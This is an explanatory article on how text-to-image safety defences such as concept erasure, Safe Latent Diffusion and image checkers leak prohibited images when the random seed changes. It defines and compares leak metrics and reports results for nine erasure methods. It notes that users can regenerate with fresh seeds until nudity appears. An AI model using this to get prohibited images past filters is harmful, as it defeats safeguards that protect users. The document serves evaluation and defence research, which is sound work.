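# Robustness of text-to-image safety defences across random seeds

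## Seeds, image generators and safety defences

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or DALL·E, produces a picture from a written description called the prompt. These models learn from huge collections of captioned images, many taken from the web, and can reproduce content in those collections, including nudity, gore and the faces of real people. Developers and researchers therefore add defences, which are any measures meant to stop a model from delivering prohibited images. A leak is a picture that shows prohibited content even though the defence is on.

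An image generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt because each run starts from random numbers, which are determined by a seed. Changing the seed can change the pose, the composition and sometimes the amount of clothing. A defence can therefore work with one seed and fail with another, even when the prompt and all other settings stay the same. Robustness across seeds is the degree to which a defence keeps working when the seed changes.

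### From seed to picture

The seed is a whole number that the user or the software gives to a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value into a long, repeatable stream of random-looking numbers. The software uses this stream to fill an array with independent draws from a Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). This array is the initial noise, and in Stable Diffusion v1.4 it has 16,384 entries for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The same seed gives the same array on the same software, but nearby seeds do not give similar arrays. The arrays from seeds 42 and 43 are as unrelated as those from 42 and 9,000,000.

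A diffusion model turns this noise into a picture step by step. At each step, a neural network takes the current noisy array, the step number and the prompt, and estimates the noise in the array. The sampler, the procedure that runs the steps, uses this estimate to compute a slightly cleaner array. In the widely used latent diffusion models, the array is a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder converts it to pixels after the last step (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*).

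Whether the initial noise alone settles the picture depends on the sampler. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, gave one update rule that covers both cases:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat{x}_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)+\sigma_t z$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy array at step $t$, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise estimate, $\hat{x}_0$ is the guess at the clean image after subtracting that estimate, the $\alpha$ values are fixed constants, and $z$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. If $\sigma_t$ is zero at every step, the last term vanishes, giving the DDIM sampler, in which the prompt, settings and initial noise completely determine the picture. A particular positive value of $\sigma_t$ gives the older DDPM sampler, which adds new noise during sampling. Values in between interpolate between the two samplers (*An overview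 of diffusion models for generative artificial intelligence*, 2024).

With a noise-adding sampler, the seed can still reproduce a picture exactly if it also controls the later random draws. The initial noise alone is no longer enough, because two runs from the same starting array can end in different pictures. Song and colleagues also noticed that DDIM pictures that start from the same initial noise share their high-level features even when the number of steps differs, while DDPM pictures do not.

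Many newer systems, including FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5, are flow models. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Ziv and Sharif, 2026) explains how they work. Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$ as $(1-\sigma)x_0+\sigma x_1$, which traces a straight line from image to noise as $\sigma$ goes from 0 to 1. The network learns the velocity along that line. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and follows the predicted velocity back to $\sigma=0$. These steps solve a differential equation numerically, and the ordinary solver adds no further noise, so here too the initial noise determines the image.

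The guidance scale governs how hard the prompt pulls. At each step the sampler runs the network twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference:

$$\tilde{\epsilon}=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

With $w=1$ this is the plain prediction for the prompt, and larger values of $w$ push further in the same direction. Flow models do the same with velocities. FLUX Dev takes $w$ as an extra input and needs only one pass. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022), which introduced the technique, reports that stronger guidance makes individual samples more faithful but reduces variety across samples. *Initialization is Half the Battle* (2026) found the same loss of diversity in Stable Diffusion v1.4 as $w$ rose from 3.5 to 7.5. Images from different seeds resemble each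 other more under strong guidance, so a leak rate measured at one scale may not hold at another.

In Ziv and Sharif's experiments, cutting the number of steps also consistently raised the share of unsafe pictures. They give defaults of 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev. They used 4 steps for "few-step" models, which developers train to imitate a slower model in a few large steps. A test of seeds therefore has to keep the sampler, the guidance scale and the step count fixed, so that their effects are not mistaken for the seed's.

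### Four places for a defence

Defences act at different points on the path from prompt to picture, and the point decides how the seed can affect them.

A prompt filter runs before the image generator samples any noise. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words. More complex filters convert the prompt to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), for example, passes the embedding through a small additional network and compares the result with sets of benign and harmful concepts. In both cases the decision depends only on the text, so it is the same for every seed unless the filter itself uses randomness.

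Many prompts do get through, because a prompt's wording doesn't reliably predict whether the picture will be unsafe. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, scored several prompt sets for toxicity and had human annotators label the pictures that Stable Diffusion v1.4 made from them. One set, 4chan, consisted entirely of highly toxic prompts, and 23% of its pictures were unsafe. In another set, I2P, only 1.5% of the prompts were highly toxic, yet 41% of the pictures were unsafe. Many of the toxic prompts were opinions that gave the model little to draw.

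Guidance during sampling works on the noisy array. The standard example is *Safe Latent Diffusion* (SLD; Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022). Ordinary guidance needs two noise predictions. SLD adds a third, for a text that lists unwanted content ("hate, harassment, violence" and so on), and steers the sampler away from that prediction. It does this only in entries of the array where a threshold test indicates that the user's prompt is moving the image towards the unwanted content. In most configurations the correction starts after a warm-up, so that the overall composition can form first. The warm-up ranges from 15 steps in the weakest setting to none in the strongest.

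SLD recomputes its correction at every step from the current array, which is derived from the initial noise, so the correction differs from seed to seed. Over ten images for each I2P prompt, the share that two detectors classed as inappropriate fell from 39% without SLD to 9% at its strongest setting. Schramowski and colleagues suspect that most of the images still flagged were false alarms.

Concept erasure, which many researchers call unlearning, changes a model's weights so that the model no longer produces a chosen concept. The alternative is to train a new model on cleaned data, which takes a lot of compute. The developers of Stable Diffusion 2.0 did this, using 150,000 GPU-hours, but Gandikota and colleagues still found 417 pictures with exposed body parts in the new model's output for the I2P prompts, compared with 796 for version 1.4.

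Their own method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and trains new weights $\theta$ until the prediction for the concept $c$ points away from the concept. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes the loss, the quantity that training makes small, as an average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\varnothing,t)]\big)\big\|_2^2$$

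The large bracket is the guidance formula above with $w=-\eta$, so ESD trains the weights to reproduce the effect of guidance away from the concept. If the fit were perfect and the prediction for the empty prompt did not change, a user who prompted with the erased concept and increased the guidance would only push the image further from that concept.

The fit is not perfect. Training consists of 1,000 updates, each on a single partly denoised picture that the model under training generates for the concept. Those pictures cover very little of the noise that later users will draw, which is one possible reason why particular noise still produces the concept.

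ESD has two versions. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters the network, and suits erasing concepts that the prompt names, such as an artist. ESD-u changes the other layers and suits erasing content such as nudity, which often appears even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents Unified Concept Editing (UCE), which erases concepts without training. UCE solves in closed form for new key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers. The new matrices map the erased concept's text to the outputs that a harmless or empty phrase used to produce, and they keep the old outputs for a list of protected concepts. The edit takes under a minute and involves no noise, so the altered text signal is the same for every seed.

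An erased model uses the same weights for every seed, but its images still depend on the initial noise, so the erasure can succeed on one seed and fail on another. How likely that is may depend on what erasure does inside the model. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish between methods that steer generation away from a concept while leaving the underlying knowledge in place and methods that lower the likelihood of the concept itself. If the knowledge remains, it would be unsurprising for the concept to appear on some seeds.

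An image checker is a classifier that runs on the finished picture and withholds it if the score is too high. The one that ships with Stable Diffusion returns a black image instead. The checker's rule is fixed, but each seed produces a different picture, so both its decisions and its mistakes on one prompt can vary by seed. Chen and colleagues group SLD and the image checker together as "post-hoc correction". For questions about seeds, it is better to treat them separately, because SLD changes the denoising process while the checker only accepts or rejects the finished picture.

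### Prompts and detectors for testing

Researchers test a defence by running a set of prompts through the protected model. A classifier, called a detector, labels each picture safe or unsafe, and the researchers count the unsafe ones as leaks.

The most common prompt set for this purpose is I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), which Schramowski and colleagues published with SLD. It contains 4,703 user-written prompts, collected by searching the site Lexica for 26 keywords and phrases related to violence, sexual content, self-harm and similar content. Lexica stores the seed, guidance scale and image size used for each picture, and I2P includes the settings needed to reproduce its results.

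*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a broader set of prompts in six categories: harm (6,326 prompts), nudity (4,518), celebrities, copyrighted characters, objects and art styles. Ziv and Sharif used a random 1,000 prompts from NSFW-56k, a collection of nudity prompts, for their main experiments because they found I2P not explicit enough.

Four detectors recur in this literature, and all of them make errors. NudeNet finds exposed body parts and marks each with a box and a confidence score, and the tester chooses which parts and what confidence count as unsafe. Open-NSFW2, a reimplementation of a classifier that Yahoo released, scores the whole picture from 0 to 1 for sexual content. Q16 returns a yes or no for a much wider range of inappropriate material, including violence. The Stable Diffusion safety checker, which is also used as a defence, returns a yes or no based on image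 embeddings from CLIP, a model that places texts and pictures in a common space.

### One picture per prompt

Testers differ in how many pictures they make per prompt. Schramowski and colleagues made ten for each I2P prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues had annotators label one. A fixed-seed test makes one picture per prompt with a preset seed. It takes little compute, anyone can repeat it, and it allows a fair comparison between two defences because both start from identical noise.

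But a fixed-seed test records only one outcome for each prompt, and for many prompts that outcome depends largely on the seed. Ren and colleagues measured each prompt's "effectiveness", the share of its images over several random seeds that show the unwanted content when no defence is on. Most I2P prompts score low. If a prompt produces nudity on one seed in five, the bare model will pass a fixed-seed test four times out of five, and a defence that does nothing would appear to have blocked the nudity in those cases.

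Users are not limited to one seed. Someone who gets a harmless picture can press "generate" again, which normally draws a new seed, and can do this twenty times in a few minutes without changing the prompt. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* that a model can pass a benchmark that uses one fixed seed and still be unsafe on other, equally ordinary seeds.

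## Metrics for leakage over several seeds

A test over several seeds generates $K$ images for each of $N$ prompts, each with a different seed. A detector labels every image, and the results form a grid with one row per prompt. The entry $b_{i,j}$ is 1 if the detector labels image $j$ of prompt $i$ as a leak, and 0 otherwise.

The metrics in this literature summarise that grid in different ways, and the same set of images can yield a leak rate of 5% or 64% depending on the metric.

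### Leaks per image

The basic quantity is the per-prompt leak probability, $p_i$, which is the chance that a fresh random seed gives a leak for prompt $i$ with the model, the defence and all sampling settings held fixed. Testers can't observe $p_i$ directly, so they estimate it as the share of leaks in the prompt's row. For example, 2 leaks in 20 images give an estimate of 10%. With only one image, the estimate has to be 0% or 100%.

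The image-level leak rate is the share of all images that leak:

$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_{i,j}$$

This metric estimates the mean of $p_i$ over the prompts, and so the share of pictures delivered for these prompts that will show prohibited content. Schramowski and colleagues call it the "inappropriate probability", and Ziv and Sharif call it the mean unsafe detection rate.

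A fixed-seed test estimates the same quantity, as long as its preset seed is typical. Extra seeds make the estimate more precise but don't change it on average. The raw number of leaks rises because there are more images. Komaei Koma and colleagues ran 200 nudity prompts through a model edited with ESD and counted 28 leaks with the fixed seed and 510 with 20 random seeds per prompt. They warn against comparing these counts directly. The leak rates per image were 14.0% with the fixed seed and 12.75% with the random seeds.

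The image-level rate therefore does not show what happens when a user repeatedly tries the same prompt. To measure that, the tester has to count prompts instead of images.

### Leaks per prompt

The any-of-$k$ rate is the share of prompts for which at least one of $k$ seeds leaks. If the tester makes exactly $k$ images per prompt, it is

$$R_{\text{any}}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{1\le j\le k}b_{i,j}$$

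The maximum in a row is 1 if the row contains any leak and 0 otherwise. In terms of the underlying probabilities, the expected value is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

because $(1-p_i)^k$ is the chance that $k$ independent seeds all come out safe. The metric answers a question about persistence: if users generate $k$ images from each prompt, for what share of the prompts will they see prohibited content at least once?

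Its complement, $1-R_{\text{any}}(k)$, is the share of prompts that stay safe on all $k$ seeds. This is the more natural figure for a developer who wants to promise that a prompt is safe to reuse, but it always refers to a particular $k$. A prompt that leaks on 5% of seeds will still produce no leaks in a test of 20 seeds about a third of the time.

Ziv and Sharif call the any-of-$k$ rate Unsafe@k, and use NudeNet@k and SD-Checker@k for the versions that rely on a single detector. They set $k$ to 5 throughout. Their reasons were that images are easy to regenerate and that few-step models may produce images that vary less across seeds. In red-teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system fail, a common label for this kind of rate is ASR-N, the attack success rate when each prompt gets N attempts.

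Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both kinds of rate in *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*. Their defence, SafeDIG, adjusts a model's internal activations during generation. They made 10 images for each I2P prompt, 47,030 in all, and counted an image as unsafe if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it. They call the image-level leak rate the "line-level" unsafe rate and the any-of-10 rate the "prompt-level" unsafe rate.

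Xue and colleagues label both the line-level and prompt-level rates "ASR" in their results, so an ASR figure reported without its level could be either. For FLUX.1 Dev without a defence, the line-level rate is 24.7% and the prompt-level rate is 54.0%.

A defence can even lower one of the two rates while raising the other. When Xue and colleagues adapted an erasure method called SAeUron to FLUX.1 Dev, the line-level rate fell to 21.0% while the prompt-level rate rose to 57.3%. The model produced fewer unsafe images, but they came from more prompts. A tester who looked only at images would therefore see an improvement, even though fewer prompts were safe to reuse.

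### Two defences with the same leak rate

The two rates can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a tester runs 100 prompts through two defences, with 20 seeds per prompt. Under defence A, every prompt has a 5% chance of leaking on each seed. Under defence B, five prompts leak on every seed and the other 95 never leak. Each defence produces about 100 leaks in 2,000 images, so both have an image-level leak rate of about 5%.

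For defence A, the chance that a given prompt stays safe on all 20 seeds is $0.95^{20}$, or about 0.36, so the any-of-20 rate is 64%. For defence B the rate is 5%, and it would still be 5% after a thousand seeds, because the same five prompts account for every leak. With five seeds the rates are 23% for A and 5% for B.

The two defences need different fixes. Under B, one image per prompt is enough to find all five bad prompts, and a filter that blocked them would stop every leak in this set. A prompt filter would not fix A, because the hundred or so leaks come from about 64 different prompts, most of which leak only once or twice, and a run with other seeds would give a different list. A developer would instead have to change the model, check the finished images or limit how often users can regenerate.

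Which defence is worse depends on how people use the system. People who generate one image per prompt will see prohibited content equally often under either defence, but those who regenerate many times are much more likely to see it under A, unless they use one of B's five bad prompts.

The within-prompt correlation, written $\rho$, measures where a defence lies between these extremes. If $m$ is the mean of the $p_i$, it is

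$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p_i)}{m(1-m)}$$

Under A all prompts have the same $p_i$, so the variance and $\rho$ are both 0. Under B each $p_i$ is either 0 or 1, so the variance is the largest possible for that mean and $\rho$ is 1.

For any defence with mean $m$, the expected any-of-$k$ rate lies between $m$ (as in B) and $1-(1-m)^k$ (as in A). The upper limit holds because the curve $1-(1-p)^k$ rises steeply at first and then flattens, so raising one prompt's $p$ above $m$ and lowering another's below $m$ by the same amount reduces the average any-of-$k$ rate.

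The share of images that leak, $m$, therefore gives only an upper bound, $1-(1-m)^{20}$, on the share of prompts that leak within 20 tries. For a defence that leaks on 5% of images, the bound is 64%, which is nearly 13 times the actual share for defence B.

### Estimating the rate from more than k images

Testers often have more than $k$ images per prompt. If they have 20 and are interested in $k=5$, using only the first five discards three quarters of the data.

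Researchers who test language models on programming had the same problem. Their usual metric, pass@k, is the share of programming problems for which at least one of $k$ generated programs passes all the tests. *PythonSaga* (2024), a programming benchmark, credits the metric to Kulal and colleagues (2019) and notes that the direct version, with $k$ programs per problem, has high variance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) offered a better estimator, which carries over to images if a leak takes the place of a passing program. For a prompt with $c$ leaks among $n$ images, where $n\ge k$, it is

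$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The denominator counts the ways to pick $k$ of the $n$ images, and the numerator counts the ways to pick $k$ images that are all safe. The fraction is therefore the share of $k$-image batches without a leak, and one minus the fraction is the share with at least one. If fewer than $k$ images are safe, every batch contains a leak and the estimate is 1. The tester computes the estimate for each prompt and averages over the prompts.

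The estimator is unbiased, which means that it equals the true value on average over many repeated tests. Any particular batch of $k$ images comes from $k$ independent seeds, so the chance that the whole batch is safe is $(1-p)^k$. The fraction averages over all such batches, so its expected value is also $(1-p)^k$.

Take a prompt with 2 leaks in 20 images, and let $k$ be 5. There are 15,504 ways to pick 5 images out of 20, and 8,568 of them avoid both leaks:

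$$1-\frac{\binom{18}{5}}{\binom{20}{5}}=1-\frac{8{,}568}{15{,}504}\approx 0.447$$

The obvious alternative is to estimate $p$ as $2/20=0.1$ and plug it into the formula for $k$ seeds:

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{c}{n}\Big)^k=1-0.9^5\approx 0.410$$

This plug-in estimate is too low because, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* explains, it amounts to drawing $k$ samples from the pool with replacement. Five real seeds give five different images, but five draws from a pool of 20 will often include a repeat and so have fewer chances to hit a leak.

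The same point follows from the shape of the curve. The estimate $c/n$ scatters around the true $p$. Because the curve flattens, an overestimate of $p$ raises the result less than an equal underestimate lowers it, so the average result is below the true value.

Generating more images per prompt reduces the downward bias because $c/n$ then scatters less, but adding more prompts does not, because each prompt's estimate is biased in the same way. The bias is worst when $k$ is close to $n$. If a prompt leaks once in 20 images and the tester wants the any-of-20 rate, the unbiased estimator gives 1, while the plug-in gives 0.64 even though the prompt did leak within its 20 seeds.

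The bias also distorts comparisons between tests that use different numbers of images. Sample sizes vary widely in programming tests. *PythonSaga* cites one project that generated 200 programs per problem for open-source models and 20 for models that it could reach only through a company's interface. With the plug-in formula, the second group would score lower simply because it had fewer samples. In a safety test, a lower score means a safer model, so generating fewer images would make a model look safer.

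The shortcut $1-(1-p)^k$ underestimates leakage on average when $p$ is each prompt's own estimated rate, and tends to overestimate it when $p$ is the overall image-level rate. The size of the overestimate depends on how much the prompts differ.

One batch of $n$ images per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the any-of-$k$ rate for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, so a tester can plot the curve up to $k = n$ without generating more images. Twenty images per prompt can't give an unbiased estimate of the any-of-100 rate, which requires either more images or an assumption about how $p$ varies between prompts.

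### Prompts that passed a first test

Komaei Koma and colleagues wanted to know how much a pass on a fixed-seed test is worth. They ran each prompt once with the benchmark's preset seed and dropped every prompt that leaked. They then ran the remaining prompts with 20 other seeds and reported the share of the new images that leaked. This is the re-emergence rate. If $S$ is the set of prompts that passed, $|S|$ is their number and $b_{i,j}$ now refers to the $K$ new images, it is

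$$R_{\text{re}}=\frac{1}{K\,|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_{i,j}$$

A little algebra shows how it relates to the other metrics. If the preset seed behaves like any other random seed, a prompt passes with probability $1-p_i$ and then leaks on a new seed with probability $p_i$. Over a large set of prompts the re-emergence rate is therefore close to

$$\frac{\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)}{\sum_i(1-p_i)}=m(1-\rho)$$

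where $m$ is again the mean leak probability and $\rho$ the within-prompt correlation. Under defence A, with $\rho=0$, the rate is 5%, the same as the image-level leak rate. The prompts that passed are no safer than the ones that failed, so the test was useless for telling them apart. Under defence B it is zero, because the single image had already exposed all five bad prompts.

The re-emergence rate is therefore best compared with the image-level leak rate. If the two are nearly equal, passing on one seed gives almost no information about whether a prompt will leak on others. If re-emergence is much lower, the fixed-seed test found most of the prompts that leak.

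The rate is the percentage of new images that leak, although those images come from a set of prompts that passed the first test. Under defence A, about 95 prompts pass that test, and about 61 of those leak at least once in 20 new seeds. A paper could fairly report this as "5% of new images" or as "64% of the prompts that passed".

Re-emergence rates for different defences can also refer to different prompts, because each rate covers only the prompts that the defence passed at the first seed. A weak defence may fail on all the difficult prompts at that seed, which removes them from the calculation, while a stronger one passes some of them and is tested on them again with 20 more seeds. The share of prompts that failed the first test should therefore appear beside each rate.

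### Expected maximum scores

All the metrics so far treat an image as either safe or unsafe. Detectors such as Open-NSFW2 return a graded score, and a tester may want to know how bad the worst image is. If $s_{i,j}$ is the score of image $j$ of prompt $i$, the expected maximum score over $k$ seeds is

$$E_{\text{seeds}}(k)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k}s_{i,j}\Big]$$

The maximum score over $k$ images, averaged over prompts, measures how severe the worst image is on average. If every score is 0 or 1, the maximum is 1 exactly when at least one image leaks, so the metric equals the any-of-$k$ rate.

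The idea came to image safety from work on text. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) studied how often language models produce insulting or hateful text. They collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web, had each model continue each one 25 times, and scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial toxicity detector. They took the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averaged these maxima over the prompts to get the expected maximum toxicity. They also reported an any-of-25 rate, the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

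A later multilingual benchmark, *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), gives both formulas for 10 continuations per prompt and adds the average score over all continuations. The maximum is always over random samples for a single prompt, which for an image generator means over seeds.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, who test whether language models have really lost the knowledge that developers tried to remove, extended the unbiased estimator to such scores. The tester generates $n\ge k$ outputs for a prompt and sorts their scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(n)}$. With its terms rearranged, the estimator is

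$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\frac{\binom{j-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,s_{(j)}$$

Each weight is the share of $k$-output batches in which the output at position $j$ has the highest score. For example, if four outputs score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and $k$ is 2, the maximum is 0.9 in three of the six possible pairs, 0.3 in two and 0.2 in one, so the estimate is $3.5/6\approx 0.58$.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also proved that this estimator never has a higher variance than generating one batch of $k$ outputs and taking the maximum. That simpler method is also right on average, but its result depends on which $k$ outputs came up.

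### A maximum over prompts

In *Safe Latent Diffusion*, Schramowski and colleagues report a metric with a very similar name, "expected maximum inappropriateness", but it measures something else. The two metrics are linked by a statistical technique that Gehman and colleagues used in a side experiment.

Gehman and colleagues gave the language models no prompt, only the marker that starts a text. They generated a pool of 10,000 texts per model and used a bootstrap, which repeatedly samples existing results instead of running new tests. They drew $n$ texts from the pool with replacement, recorded the highest toxicity score, and did this 1,000 times. The average of the 1,000 maxima estimates the highest toxicity score to expect among $n$ texts. Because every text began from the same marker, each maximum was taken only over random draws, not over different prompts.

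Schramowski and colleagues kept the bootstrap but filled the pool with one percentage per I2P prompt, the share of its ten images that were inappropriate. They took the maximum over the percentages for 25 prompts. For Stable Diffusion without a defence, they say a user who tries 25 prompts should expect at least one batch of images of which 96% are inappropriate. In their appendix they refer to a plot "from 10 to 200 generations", which sounds like a count of images, but they then interpret the same plot by number of prompts.

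Xue and colleagues use the same statistic and spell out the procedure. For each prompt they compute

$$u_i=100\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}b_{i,j}$$

with $K=10$. They draw 25 of these percentages with replacement, record the largest, repeat this 10,000 times, and report the mean and standard deviation of the maxima. The standard deviation describes how much the worst prompt varies from one random set of 25 to another. It is not a margin of error for the mean.

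In their main test, Gehman and colleagues take the maximum over the random draws for each prompt and then average over prompts. Schramowski and colleagues instead average over the seeds for each prompt and then take the maximum over prompts. Averaging over seeds first hides a rare bad seed, though a rare bad prompt remains visible.

Of the two invented defences, B is far worse than A by expected maximum, but far better by the any-of-20 rate. Under defence B, a set of 25 randomly drawn prompts has a 72% chance of including at least one of the five that always leak, so the expected maximum is 72%. Under defence A, each prompt leaks on 5% of seeds, and with ten images per prompt the highest percentage among 25 prompts averages about 22%. The any-of-20 rate is 64% for A and 5% for B.

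The statistic also depends on the number of images per prompt. Under defence A, with one image per prompt, every percentage is either 0 or 100, and the expected maximum is 72%, the same as for B. With ten images it is about 22%, and with thousands it would approach 5%. Most of the 22% therefore comes from chance variation in small batches. Values from two papers are comparable only if the number of prompts and the number of images per prompt are the same in both.

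Within those limits, the statistic helps identify prompts that a defence fails to handle. SLD's strongest setting cut the image-level rate sharply but lowered the expected maximum only from 0.96 to 0.60. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) applied the same measure to several image generators and found that the expected maximum after mitigation varied widely between them. It attributes this to outlier prompts that still frequently produce inappropriate images.

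Some of those outliers may come from detector errors. If the detector repeatedly flags a prompt's harmless images, that prompt looks the same as one that always leaks, and testing more prompts makes it more likely that the sample includes such a case. With 200 prompts, Schramowski and colleagues found that the expected maximum for "shocking" content was close to 100% even at SLD's strongest setting, which they attributed largely to false alarms from Q16. They questioned whether the metric is suitable when false alarms are common, and reported only the 25-prompt figures in the main part of their paper.

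## Erased concepts that return under a different seed

Published tests rarely show whether a prompt that passes on one seed would pass on another, because many generate only one image per prompt, and those that generate several tend to report only an average.

### How published tests set the seed

The simplest practice is to use one seed for the whole test. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence that combines a prompt classifier, a correction to the prompt's embedding and a check partway through generation. The test ran 10,000 prompts on five recent models, with seed 42 for every image. Between 97.9% and 98.8% of requests ended safely, counting blocked requests as safe.

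If the software resets the seed before each image, as is usual, every prompt on a given model starts from the same initial noise, so the test covers 10,000 prompts but only one noise array per model. This matters most for close comparisons. On three of the five models, *InGuard* was level with a conventional pair of prompt and image filters or ahead by at most 0.05 percentage points, which is five requests in 10,000. Another seed could easily reverse a lead that small.

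Other researchers use the seed that comes with each prompt, as Tu, Feng and colleagues (2025) did for the I2P prompts in *CE-SDWV*. Their method erases a concept by removing the parts of the prompt's embedding that carry it. Seeds that vary from prompt to prompt cover far more of the possible noise than a single seed does, although each prompt still gets only one image. Shared seeds can also save researchers from rerunning competing methods, and Tu and colleagues took nearly all their figures for those methods from earlier papers.

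The object and art style evaluations followed UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark whose official code specifies five seeds: 188, 288, 588, 688 and 888. Testing on five seeds is better than testing on one, but if every group uses the same five, the methods remain untested on all other seeds.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, made four images for each of 5,056 prompts about everyday objects to check whether erasure was consistent across images from the same prompt. They used the same seeds before and after erasure. About 92% of the images for a concept showed it before erasure, and about 23% to 35% still did after erasure with one of six methods. This main measure is an average, so it doesn't show whether the same prompts fail every time.

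Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) had already used larger numbers of seeds in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, an audit of ten Stable Diffusion models that were among the most downloaded in June 2024. They ran each of 50 prompts 20 times per model, with a new seed each time. On average, 35.5% of the images were safe, and the share for individual models ranged from 18% to 55%, with Stable Diffusion 3 the highest. They compared models without testing added defences, and reported results as shares of images for each model and category of prompt.

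None of these tests followed up the prompts that had passed once to see whether they would pass again.

### One seed against twenty

Komaei Koma and colleagues drew 200 prompts at random from the nudity prompts in Six-CD and ran them through Stable Diffusion 1.4, first without a defence and then with each of nine published defences. Each version of the model made one image per prompt with the benchmark's fixed seed (200 images), then 20 per prompt with random seeds (4,000 images). An image counted as a leak if Open-NSFW2 scored it above 0.5. The counts are averages over ten runs.

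The prompts were unusually explicit. *InGuard* notes that Six-CD keeps a prompt only if it produces unsafe images in at least four of five generations. This makes the test harsh, but easier to interpret than one with I2P. Without a defence, the model produced unsafe content in 85% of images, so when a defended model produces a safe image, the defence is usually the reason.

The table shows results for the defences as originally published, without the training method the same paper proposes. The percentages in the two middle columns are image-level leak rates, calculated from the counts.

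| Defence | How it works | Leaks with the fixed seed (of 200) | Leaks with 20 seeds (of 4,000) | Re-emergence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 169 (84.5%) | 3,408 (85.2%) | 70% |
| UCE | Closed-form edit of cross-attention | 71 (35.5%) | 1,339 (33.5%) | 25% |
| MACE | Small add-on modules in the attention layers | 61 (30.5%) | 1,235 (30.9%) | 22% |
| FMN | Training that weakens the concept's attention maps | 152 (76.0%) | 3,245 (81.1%) | 55% |
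| SalUn | Training of only the most influential weights | 4 (2.0%) | 88 (2.2%) | 1% |
| SAFREE | Changes to the embedding and sampling, none to the weights | 82 (41.0%) | 1,436 (35.9%) | 31% |
| ESD | Training that steers away from the concept | 28 (14.0%) | 510 (12.75%) | 7% |
| ACE | Training on predictions with and without the prompt | 28 (14.0%) | 491 (12.3%) | 4% |
| EAP | Training that also protects other concepts | 65 (32.5%) | 1,142 (28.6%) | 25% |
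| RECELER | Small "eraser" modules | 39 (19.5%) | 693 (17.3%) | 12% |

The leak rates hardly change between the two tests, for ESD or any other defence. The largest gap is about five percentage points. Six of the nine defences did slightly worse on the fixed seed, and three did slightly better.

The fixed seed also ranked the defences in nearly the same order as the 20 seeds did. ESD and ACE tied on the fixed seed and were almost equal over 20. Only MACE and EAP changed places, and they were just two points apart on the fixed seed. A researcher asking which of these defences leaks least on such prompts would have reached much the same answer with 200 images as with 4,000.

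This shows that the benchmark's seed was fairly typical. Other fixed seeds may not be, and whether a seed is typical cannot be determined from a test that uses it for every prompt.

### What a pass on the fixed seed is worth

The last column covers only the prompts that passed on the fixed seed. For ESD, 172 of the 200 prompts passed, and 7% of their new images leaked.

ESD's rate for all 200 prompts was 12.75%, so passing once roughly halved the risk on the next seed. For ACE the rate fell further, from 12.3% to 4%. For EAP it fell only from 28.6% to 25%, and for SAFREE from 35.9% to 31%, so passing once under either of those two lowered the risk on the next seed only slightly.

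The 172 prompts that passed under ESD account for 3,440 images over 20 seeds, so a 7% leak rate gives about 240 leaks. If the new seeds behaved like those in the main test, the remaining 270 or so of ESD's 510 leaks came from the 28 prompts that failed, which would have leaked on nearly half of their images. In that case, the fixed seed caught the prompts that leak most often but missed the prompts that produced almost half of all the leaks.

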